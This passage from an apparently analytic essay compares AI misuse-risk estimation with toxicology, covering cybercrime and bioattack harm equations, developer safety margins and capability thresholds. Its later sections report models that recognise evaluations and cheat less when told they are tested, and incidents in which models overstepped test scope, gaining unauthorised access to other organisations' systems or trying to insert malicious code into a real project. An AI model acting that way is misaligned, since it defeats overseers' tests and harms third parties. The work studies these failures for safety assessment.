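Their conclusion about vetted access is much weaker because it depends on multipliers that nobody has measured. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) instead asked cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters how release conditions would affect the risk from worms, which are malware that spreads by itself, if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the powerful exploits that the worst worms need. If the AI had downloadable weights and no safeguards, the median expert put the chance of a worm causing at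 least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, 3.5 times the figure without such AI. The median forecaster put it at 15%, three times the figure without such AI.

The median respondent thought that keeping the model behind a public service with safeguards, or giving defenders a four-month head start, would reduce the risk. But respondents disagreed widely about how much, and each round had only 17 to 21 of them. They generally expected safeguards to stop mostly low-skilled attackers. By contrast, the multipliers in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* imply that safety filters cut exposure by 40% for the least skilled attackers and by 55% for the most skilled. The respondents' view seems more plausible, because skilled attackers should be better at getting around filters.

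### Why biology has no number

For biological attacks, the researchers set up the same equation with casualties in place of dollars but did not fill in the values. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that the number of attempts per year is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Researchers can use breach reports to correct bad cybercrime estimates, but for biology they would have to rely on specialists' opinions about attacks that have never happened.

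AI tests don't fill the gap, because models already score near the maximum on questions about planning an attack, and few or no tests cover the later, practical stages. The researchers found no test that covers the whole process, has been independently validated and still leaves room for better models to score higher.

The researchers take some reassurance from the practical stages, which depend on materials and hands-on skill that AI can't easily supply. The equation multiplies the chances of success at each stage, so a very low chance at one stage keeps the overall chance low. But even a small rise in a low overall chance can add many expected deaths. Suppose AI raises the chance of success in planning from 50% to 90%, while the chance of completing the practical work stays at 1%. The overall chance then rises from 0.5% to 0.9%, which increases expected casualties by 80%. If a successful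 attack would kill a million people, that is 4,000 more expected deaths per attempt. The researchers also warn that AI design tools and laboratory automation are already making the practical stages easier.

They want specialists' estimates of how much AI changes each stage, with the uncertainty stated. A group led by the research organization FAR.AI is working on this. Until it has results, declining to give a number seems right, because any figure would be based entirely on assumptions.

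### Starting from how often a model fails

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, which dates from January 2026, proposes a different formula:

Expected harm = failure rate × prevalence × severity

The failure rate is the share of test requests where the model gives a response it shouldn't. Prevalence covers how often such requests occur in real use and how often a failure has consequences. Severity is the harm from each failure that has consequences.

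The paper's worked example estimates how much a company might have to pay each year because its GPT-4 Turbo chatbot reproduces copyrighted material. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that produce copyrighted material | 0.6% | An AI benchmark |
| Queries that are jailbreaks | 1% | About a million real queries |
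| Failures that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% | US copyright lawsuits divided by takedown notices |
| Queries per year | 3.65 million | A platform with 1,000 daily users |
| Typical award | $31,591 | 202 US awards from 2011 to 2020 |

These factors multiply to about $14,000 a year. The researchers round each factor and report about $10,000 as an illustration, not a forecast.

Even the order of magnitude of the expected cost is uncertain. The typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to rare, enormous awards. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread the paper reports, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher, and the expected cost is nearly $180,000. Other errors probably inflate the estimate. Most jailbreaks have nothing to do with copyright, and most copyright holders will never find out what a chatbot told one user, so the share of failures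 that end in court would be far below 0.2%.

Another example in the paper is closer to toxicology, because the user is the person at risk. The researchers estimated how many American teenagers ask each chatbot for mental-health advice and how serious the shortcomings in its answers are. In conversations about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate answers equally often, 12.5% of the time, so a safety benchmark alone would have shown no difference between them. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because ChatGPT has far more teenage users.

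The formula works best for common harms like these, where developers have data on real use. It's less suitable for rare attacks, since a million ordinary queries may include none from someone planning a serious attack. It also doesn't subtract a baseline, so it counts a pirated article as harm from AI even if the user could have found it with a search engine. The equation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is therefore the better starting point for misuse, although its inputs are harder to measure.

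### Multiplied uncertainty and correlated factors

Both formulas multiply several uncertain numbers. If the errors are independent and each factor is probably within a multiple *k* of its true value, the multiple for the product is approximately

*K* = exp(√((ln *k*₁)² + (ln *k*₂)² + …))

For the cybercrime estimate, suppose the baseline, the number of extra attempts and the success rate could each be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. This factor is invented, because the researchers left a full uncertainty calculation for later. The product could then be wrong by a factor of about 6.7, so the total for public access would lie between about $10 billion and $455 billion, all of it above $1 billion. For vetted users, suppose the release multiplier could also be wrong by a factor of 10. The range then runs from $16 million to $6.3 billion, so the calculation can't show whether the true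 figure is above or below $1 billion.

If the errors are correlated, the ranges widen further. Someone who overestimates how good AI is at hacking may overestimate both the success rate and the number of criminals it attracts. In the worst case, all three errors go in the same direction and the factors multiply to 27, so the range for public access would be $2.5 billion to $1.8 trillion.

If the quantities themselves are correlated, multiplying their averages gives the wrong answer, as it does for the steps of an attack. Suppose 900 amateurs each have a 5% chance of doing $10,000 of damage, and 100 professionals each have a 50% chance of doing $1 million. The expected harm is about $50 million. Multiplying the 1,000 attackers by their average chance of success and average damage gives about $10 million, because it ignores that the attackers most likely to succeed also do the most damage.

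If vetting keeps out 99% of the amateurs and half of the professionals, it excludes 94% of attackers but prevents only half of the harm. A developer could therefore cut the number of attackers with access by 98.5% and still miss the paper's target by a wide margin. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* partly addresses this problem by treating routes and skill levels separately. But it treats the routes as independent, although criminals often use passwords stolen through phishing to launch ransomware attacks.

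In the formula based on failure rates, prevalence and failure are probably correlated too. Users repeat and share the jailbreaks that work, so real traffic is likely to contain more of them than a fixed set of test prompts. But the developer may block them once they become popular, so the direction of the error is hard to predict.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers have no specific guidance on presenting such estimates so that they are useful for decisions but still show the uncertainty. A reasonable start would be to give a range for each release condition and list the assumptions that affect it most. More uplift trials would narrow the range only partly, because they measure attackers' success. In the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues, experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack,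 than about probabilities of success. Researchers will need better records of real attacks to estimate those quantities.

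## Safety margins and extrapolation for AI capability thresholds

Until better records of real attacks exist, developers can't estimate harm reliably enough to base decisions on the estimates, so they mostly rely on capability thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests using risk estimates to help set those thresholds. A developer or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, such as a given rise in the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Modellers then estimate the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit, and developers use this estimate to help set the capability threshold.

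A toxicologist sets a reference dose well below the level at which harm begins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that AI capability thresholds should also include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. But none of the 12 developers it reviewed had said what combination of probability and severity of harm it would accept. Developers have therefore built margins without first working out where unacceptable harm begins, which is like applying safety factors without a point of departure.

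### The margins developers have used

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, from September 2023, treated a model as crossing its threshold if the model already had certain dangerous abilities or could gain them through later improvements costing less than 1% of its training cost. The policy also included a sixfold "scaling buffer" to leave room for models to grow between rounds of tests.

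In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict buffers with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team, commenting on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, wrote that the tests had missed a significant amount of ability, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds for this not to matter. The margin was large enough to cover this error, which nobody had planned for, only because the models of 2024 were still weak.

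Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) required a model to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold but gave no number. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below, it would act as if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic would repeat its full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or after six months of other improvements. The interval had been three months, but Anthropic found that this led to rushed tests. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepted six months for the time being, but argued that relying on old tests and a buffer would become uncomfortable as models grew more dangerous and progress sped up.

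Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies less on tests chosen in advance. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their safeguards are adequate once a model passes a threshold, and commits Anthropic to reporting on its models' risks every three to six months. One of its thresholds is a doubling in the rate of AI progress, which it illustrates with an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. At ninefold annual growth, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months and a fourfold buffer about seven and a half.

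Since at least *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, Google DeepMind has set an "alert threshold" below the level it considers critical. The alert is meant to go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Under *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), the company may test more often or adjust the alert threshold if progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. The framework does not quantify this buffer. The company may also update the threshold if a model sets off the alert but staff judge it to be far from the critical level. This is reasonable when the test was poor, but it lets the company shrink the margin just as a model reaches it. In April 2026 Google DeepMind also introduced lower "tracked capability levels" for some risks, with proportionately lighter precautions.

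In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise developers to stay well below the level of human experts, for example halfway, especially if they plan to release downloadable weights. They would act when the increase in risk is "substantial" instead of waiting until it is "severe", and would place the threshold for self-replication several levels before a model can do it. But they don't want every detectable increase to count as intolerable, since that would discourage developers from measuring carefully.

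They also suggest comparing the threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval for uplift. This is their best suggestion, because a small, imprecise study then makes it harder for a model to pass, as with the BMDL. Setting the threshold "halfway" to the dangerous level is less helpful without a scale. If time horizons on hacking tasks keep doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated, a threshold at half the dangerous task length would give less than five months' warning.

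### Counterparts of the safety factors

Toxicologists divide a dose by a series of factors, but none of these frameworks does this with a measured capability. The pairings below only illustrate how someone could do it.

| Factor in toxicology | AI counterpart | Data that could set its size |
|---|---|---|
| Study too short | Weak elicitation | The same model tested with basic methods and with the best ones |
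| Animals to people | Differences between tests and real attacks | The same models on practice networks and in authorized attacks on real ones |
| Variation among people | Variation among attackers | Uplift trials in separate skill groups |
| Gaps in the database | Missing evaluations | Past cases in which a new test revealed a danger that older tests had missed |
| None | Progress before the next test | Trends in the length of tasks that models can complete |

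Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results on a simulated network by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Better tools and further training could improve results more. Google DeepMind warns that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than its own testers do. Developers could estimate the safety factor for elicitation by retesting year-old models with the newest methods and comparing the results with the originals.

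The factor for differences between tests and real attacks could raise or lower the risk estimate. Tests on practice networks without defenders overstate the danger, while tests in which the model works alone understate it by leaving out what a skilled person could add. Many companies already pay specialists to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. If those specialists let AI models attempt the same job, researchers could see how well results on practice networks predict results on real ones.

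The factor for variation among attackers should protect against people who need only a little help to succeed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* sorts attackers into five tiers, from unskilled criminals to state hackers. The factor would be the AI capability at which an average attacker becomes dangerous, divided by the lower capability at which someone in a better-prepared tier does. Trials so far have compared too few models to show either level.

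Missing evaluations are the hardest source of uncertainty to express as a numerical factor. For example, there are still no agreed tests for the practical stages of a biological attack. Toxicologists can use a factor of 3 or 10 to account for a missing animal study because they have seen many such studies of other chemicals. AI assessors have no comparable collection of past evaluations, so it would be better to build the missing test than to guess a factor.

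The factor for progress before the next test has no counterpart in toxicology, because a chemical doesn't become more potent between assessments. It is also the easiest factor to estimate. On AISI's trend, time horizons grow 1.6-fold in three months and 2.4-fold in six. These figures are too low for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't withdraw the model after the next test, so the margin has to cover any improvements people may make later.

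### Dividing hours and dividing percentages

Most current thresholds are descriptions, such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, so an assessor has nothing to divide. A time horizon would work better because hours form a ratio scale. In an invented example, researchers find that attackers start to do noticeably better once a model's time horizon reaches 100 hours. The assessor allows a factor of 2 for elicitation, 2 for the difference between tests and reality, 3 for variation among attackers, 2 for missing evaluations, and 2.4 for six months of progress:

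100 hours ÷ (2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2.4) ≈ 1.7 hours

The developer would therefore strengthen its safeguards when a model's time horizon reached 1.7 hours. Frontier models passed that point some time ago.

On AISI's trend, models would take about 27 months to go from 1.7 hours to 100 hours. Toxicology's usual factor of 100 would correspond to 31 months. Margins this large would be a much greater burden for AI than for a food additive, because the developer would have to restrict useful models for more than two years before they became dangerous. Developers and regulators will want good evidence for each factor before they accept such margins.

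Multiplying the factors may also be too cautious. If the first four were independent errors that could go in either direction, their combined effect would be about 5 instead of 24, and the threshold would be about 8 hours. This is the usual objection to multiplying safety factors for chemicals. It is weakest for elicitation, where the error nearly always goes the same way because testers are much more likely to miss an ability a model has than to find one it lacks.

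The same division doesn't work for a percentage score, because the score depends on how many easy questions the test contains. Suppose that models become dangerous at 60% on a 100-question test, so dividing by 10 gives a threshold of 6%, and a weak model scores 5%. If we add 100 easy questions that both models answer correctly, the dangerous model scores 80% and the threshold becomes 8%, but the weak model now scores 52.5%, far above it. If the questions were multiple-choice with four options, random guessing would score about 25%, which is also above both thresholds.

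An assessor who has only percentage scores can apply the safety margin to the test conditions instead of the score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for testing safeguards at Google DeepMind. Because a real attacker may try much harder than a tester, it suggests giving testers full knowledge of the safeguards or loosening the safeguards slightly. For capabilities, a developer could allow the model ten times as many tokens as the attackers it worries about could afford. Token counts are on a ratio scale, so "ten times" has a clear meaning whatever scale the final score uses.

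### The first complete attack as a trigger

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a simpler rule for hacking. A developer would set in advance how many times a model attempts The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, and allow 100 million tokens per attempt. The developer would have to strengthen its safeguards as soon as the model's completion rate was distinguishably above zero.

The main argument for the rule is that it would treat developers equally. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified the model as "High" in cyber capability, added safeguards and started a programme for vetted users. Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so the result didn't trigger any of the policy's protocols. Under the proposed rule, both companies would have had to act.

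The researchers didn't want one lucky attempt to decide the outcome, so they require the lower end of an exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval to be above zero. But this rule is the same as acting after any success, because the lower end is above zero whenever at least one attempt succeeds, however many were made. With one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25%.

That may still be a sensible rule, since a model that has completed an attack once is clearly able to do so. The larger problem is that after ten failed attempts, as with ten unaffected rats, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. The table shows the chance that a model triggers the rule, assuming independent attempts.

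| True completion rate | Chance of a trigger in 10 attempts | Chance of a trigger in 59 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 20% | 89% | nearly 100% |

The researchers prefer "above zero" to a rate such as 5% because a developer could dispute any specific rate. But choosing the number of attempts implicitly sets a rate. With ten attempts, a model has an even chance of triggering the rule when its true rate is about 7%. A developer that wanted to avoid triggering it would also argue for as few attempts as possible, just as a chemical company benefits from a small study when regulators use the NOAEL.

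Reversing the burden of proof would fix this. The developer would have to strengthen its safeguards unless the upper end of the interval was below, say, 5%. It could show this with no successes in 59 attempts, or one in 93. An attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 costs $85, so 59 attempts would cost about $5,000. Toxicologists and researchers who run trials with people can seldom get more data so cheaply.

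The rule also has no margin, because it triggers only once the effect it is meant to warn about has appeared. In that respect it is closer to a LOAEL than to a reference dose. An alert based on the average number of completed steps could have come earlier. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged 11 steps, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16 three months later, although neither ever completed the attack. Opus 4.5 would have triggered an alert set at 11 steps, and it was released five months before the first models that completed the attack.

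The proposal includes higher triggers for finding and exploiting unknown software flaws and for breaking into well-defended networks. These triggers matter more now that several models can complete The Last Ones or harder simulations. Testing against them will also need to account for the number of attempts.

### Extrapolating upwards

Toxicologists usually start with doses that harmed animals and extrapolate to lower ones. They may not know the shape of the dose-response curve, but they know that the substance can cause harm and that a lower dose will usually cause less. For catastrophic misuse, AI assessors have to extrapolate upward, from models that have not caused a catastrophe to more capable ones that might. A toxicologist would face the same problem if the highest dose tested harmed no animals, because the study would provide little evidence about the effects of ten times that dose.

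A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence about the models that produced it. Suppose 20 frontier models had each been public for a year without a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe could still be as high as 14% per model per year, at 95% confidence. Koessler and colleagues report that UK nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year. To show from experience alone that an AI catastrophe is rarer than that, developers would need about 30,000 model-years without one.

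Developers therefore need an assumption about how capabilities grow. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities won't make large jumps if computing and research effort increase gradually. This assumption would let a developer plan for the next few generations of models, but it doesn't limit how fast those generations arrive. If AI speeds up AI research, several generations could come in one year, and a safety margin that once lasted ten months might last three.

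Gradual growth in capability can also produce a sudden rise in successful attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 equally difficult, independent steps. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack in 3% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 19%, and at 98% it completes 52%. An assessor who measured only complete attacks would see almost no success before the sharp rise and would miss the steady improvement in individual steps. This is a good reason to extrapolate from the steps, although the estimate will be wrong if a later step needs a skill that the earlier ones don't.

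AI assessors can partly reverse the direction of extrapolation by treating tokens as the dose. They can give today's model far more tokens than any likely attacker would buy, see whether it succeeds, and then work down to realistic budgets. Since newer models often do the same work for less money, a task that is expensive for today's model may be cheap for the next one. The method can't reveal abilities that today's model lacks at any budget.

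### Weak models and very many users

Capability thresholds mostly concern the strongest models. Under its framework, Google DeepMind treats a model that reaches none of the capability levels as an acceptable risk, because such a model should be unable to contribute substantially to severe harm. If this threshold assumption is right, the number of users makes no difference. Under a linear assumption, a weak model could do more harm than a strong one if enough people used it.

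In an invented example, a strong model is available to 1,000 would-be attackers and raises each one's chance of success by 10 percentage points, which adds 100 successful attacks. A weak model with a tenth of the time horizon is available to 100,000.

| Assumption | Rise in each attacker's chance with the weak model | Additional successes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 point | 1,000 |
| Squared | 0.1 points | 100 |
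| Threshold above the weak model | 0 | 0 |

The linear assumption seems more accurate for common cybercrime. Most of the additional harm that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates comes from many small attacks. Phishing emails don't require a frontier model, and a slightly better email probably fools slightly more people. There may be no capability level at which this kind of harm begins, and so no level to set a safety margin below. A developer would instead have to estimate the harm per user and multiply it by the number of users.

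Severe attacks are more complicated because attackers vary in skill. Even if each attacker needs a minimum amount of help, the curve for all of them together could rise smoothly, as it can for people with different sensitivities to a chemical. How much this matters depends on how many attackers are already close to succeeding. Suppose skill follows a bell curve, and an attack succeeds when skill plus AI assistance exceeds some level of difficulty. The table compares a small amount of assistance, a tenth of a standard deviation of skill, with a full standard deviation.

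| Difficulty | Success without AI | Added by a little help | Added by ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation above average skill | 16% | 2.5 points | 34 points |
| 5 standard deviations above average skill | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 32,000 |

For the easier attack, ten times the help adds about 13 times as many successes, so a straight line is a fair approximation. For the harder attack, it adds about 160 times as many. Both curves are smooth, but the curve for the harder attack stays so low at first that weak models add very few successes even with many users. A threshold with a safety margin below it is therefore a reasonable simplification for that attack.

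This result depends on the extreme tail of the bell curve, as does Chiu and Slob's estimate for the most sensitive person in 100,000. If highly skilled people are more common among would-be attackers than the curve implies, weak models would add more successes than the table shows. Nobody has measured how skill varies among would-be attackers, and trials with student volunteers can't reveal it.

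## Differences that safety factors do not correct

Better data on attackers' skill would help an assessor choose the size of a safety factor. But some differences between chemicals and AI models raise doubts about whether there is a stable dose-response curve to apply the factor to, and a larger factor doesn't resolve those doubts.

### Attackers and defenders react

Attackers choose their targets and methods, but people exposed to a chemical don't choose how sensitive they are to it. Suppose criminals can use either phishing, which succeeds 30% of the time, or password guessing, which succeeds 20% of the time and pays the same when it works. They all use phishing until a new email filter halves its success rate to 15%, then switch to guessing passwords. Successful attacks fall by only a third, whereas halving the dose of a chemical with a linear dose-response curve would halve the number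 of illnesses.

Defenders change the curve too. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. An uplift estimate based on the older safeguards would have been out of date for the newer model. A good risk model can also make its own forecast wrong, because companies can prevent the predicted damage by strengthening the step of an attack where the model shows AI helps criminals most.

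Jackson and colleagues criticize most current risk models for describing a single attack against a fixed defence, when a real attack may last for weeks while both sides react. Modellers could instead simulate many individual attackers and defenders, each responding to the others. But they would have to estimate those responses, and the estimates could add more uncertainty than the simulation removes.

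The best defence of the borrowed method is that dose-response curves in medicine also change over time. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so a dose that once cured an infection may no longer work. Doctors still rely on dose-response data, and laboratories keep retesting the drugs. An AI curve could likewise be useful as an estimate, marked with its date, of what would happen if nobody changed tactics. It would be much less reliable as a forecast for several years ahead because criminals, unlike bacteria, can read the published results and change tactics in response.

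### Models that recognize tests

Unlike laboratory rats, which can't work out what an experiment is for, AI models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

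A model can consider this possibility and then do what it would have done anyway, so the 96% isn't the share of misleading results. Anthropic has a measure closer to what an assessor needs. It uses AI reviewers to examine a model's internal activity and judge whether the model treated a situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

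One small experiment suggests that models can behave very differently when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that was easy to cheat on. Adding a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but hardly changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The paper describes these results as very tentative. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models have also become better at recognizing tests, going from almost never doing so to nearly matching American models within a few months.

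To see why a safety factor can't correct for this, suppose that a model recognizes 96% of tests, always behaves well when it does, and misbehaves in 1% of all test runs. All the misbehaviour then comes from the 4% of runs that it didn't recognize, so its true rate is

0.01 ÷ 0.04 = 25%

Suppose a model shows a behaviour in 1% of tests. If recognizing a test makes no difference to its behaviour, the true rate is also 1%. If the model suppresses the behaviour when it recognizes a test, the true rate is higher, but the test results are the same. A safety factor of 25 would be enough in this example, but if the model recognized every test, the measured rate would be zero and no factor would be large enough.

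Regulators have dealt with a similar problem in car emissions. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring emissions from cars as they drove, and the European Union later made road tests compulsory. The equivalent for AI is to compare test results with records of real use.

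Bad results also remain informative. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that the people involved were simulated. The investigation found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for that belief, and often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. Good results are harder to interpret. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training could explain the improvement, but so could better recognition of tests.

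### A substance that changes within months

A rodent cancer study takes two years, and the chemical does not change in that time. If AISI's trend continued for two years, the time horizon of the best models on hacking tasks would grow about 34-fold. Individual models change as well. Developers adjust safeguards, users connect models to new tools, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it (train it further on examples they choose). By the time researchers had measured a model's curve as carefully as toxicologists measure a chemical's, few people would still be using that version.

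A safety factor for progress between tests accounts for rising scores but assumes that the known relationship between scores and risk still holds. A new tool can change that relationship by letting models with modest scores complete a step that used to stop them.

A new model can be treated as a new dose, instead of a new substance, only if models with equal benchmark scores are about equally useful to attackers. Murray and colleagues link their risk estimates to benchmark scores partly to allow this treatment. Once experts have estimated the risk at each level of ability, a developer can look up the level that a new model has reached without asking them again. Toxicologists do something similar when they estimate the effects of an untested chemical from those of chemicals with a similar structure. However, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did equally well on AISI's short hacking tasks but not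 on its simulated networks, so it isn't safe to assume that models with equal scores are equally useful to attackers.

Experts at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues generally thought that modellers should update their estimates when something important changes, not only on fixed dates. Such changes include the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, or evidence that a central assumption is false. Jackson and colleagues suggest recording every assumption and the evidence for it, so modellers know which numbers to revise. This would make the problem manageable for some time, though participants worried that the field has too few resources to keep up.

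### Many illnesses or one catastrophe

When toxicologists predict 100 additional cancers in a large population, they can usually treat the cases as roughly independent, because one person's tumour doesn't cause another's. The actual number is therefore likely to be close to 100. Deaths from an engineered pandemic would be linked, so the total could be a million or zero.

Suppose each of *N* people has a probability *p* of dying in a given year, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two people's outcomes. The average number of deaths is *Np*, whatever the correlation. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year is from the average, is

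SD = √(*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ))

The table applies this to a million people who each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying.

| Correlation | Average deaths per year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

If deaths are uncorrelated, most years have between 80 and 120 of them. If they are perfectly correlated, everyone dies in one year out of 10,000 and nobody dies in the other years. Reducing the risk tenfold would save about 90 people a year in the first case. In the second, it would lower the chance of the catastrophe to one year in 100,000, but everyone would still die if it happened.

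*Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* summarizes a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching expert teams at troubleshooting virology experiments. The increase implies at least 1,200 additional deaths a year on average. A pollutant that killed 1,200 people every year would have the same average, but its effects would show up in health statistics, and a government could try different policies and see which one worked. Twenty years without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence about which risk figure was right, because the chance of that happening is 74% at an annual risk of 1.5% and 94% at 0.3%.

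Assessors can avoid part of this problem by reporting the chance that losses exceed some amount, as Murray and colleagues propose, instead of only the average. US aviation rules already take this approach, requiring that any failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which is more than 114,000 years of continuous flying for a single aircraft. A shortage of data would still make the chance of an enormous loss hard to estimate, because it depends on the part of the distribution that researchers know least about.

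### Loss of control

In a misuse scenario, a person receives help from an AI model, and the amount of help can serve as the dose. In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system acts in ways that people don't want and can't stop, so there is no outside attacker to receive a dose. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps how sudden and gradual loss of control could each lead to harm. An assessor can use such a map to list the steps to harm, but it doesn't provide a quantity to use as the dose.

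Exposure is also different. The release multipliers in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* set the added harm from internal use at about zero, which is plausible for misuse by outsiders. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe loss-of-control risks may arise inside the developer, often long before release. For example, a model might sabotage the training of its successor.

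Even testing can be dangerous. In July 2026, UK AISI tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it tried to add malicious code to a real software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that no real-world harm resulted but treats the incident as serious.

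To keep the toxicological approach, one could define exposure as the number of times an AI system works unsupervised, and response as the share of those runs in which it does something unauthorized. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) provides figures for a rough attempt. It describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them in about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, a rate of 1 in 47,000. After it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, the total rose to four, a rate of 1 in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500 because most of the additional runs probably gave the model no opportunity to cause this kind of harm.

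Even if researchers could count only the real opportunities, a system that escaped control might copy itself or gain access to more computers, and so increase its own exposure. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with infectious diseases, and they handle it by estimating how many people each patient infects. But they get those estimates from past outbreaks, and there has never been a severe loss of control to learn from. A safety factor isn't much use without a dose to divide, so for now this looks like a limit of the method.

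### Checking estimates against what happens

Toxicologists can sometimes compare their predictions with the health of exposed people, as researchers did for radiation by studying nuclear workers. In 1988 Bruce Allen, Kenny Crump and Annette Shipp found that the potency of 23 chemicals in animals correlated strongly with their potency in people. Such checks are slow, and many chemicals never get one, but they give toxicologists some idea of how wrong an animal-based estimate is likely to be.

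Cybercrime is the easiest place to start checking AI risk models against observed harm. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI propose comparing predicted damage with the damage observed each year. If a model predicts a tenfold increase and the annual figures show no effect, the model needs review. They see this as one reason to make numerical forecasts, since a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase harm is much harder to prove wrong.

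Some forecasts are already available to check. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make accurate predictions, surveyed AI experts about the cybercrime losses that Americans would report to the FBI. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress until 2030. The last row of the table simply continues the recent trend, in which losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025.

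| Scenario | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| Recent trend continues | $27 billion | $43 billion | $87 billion |

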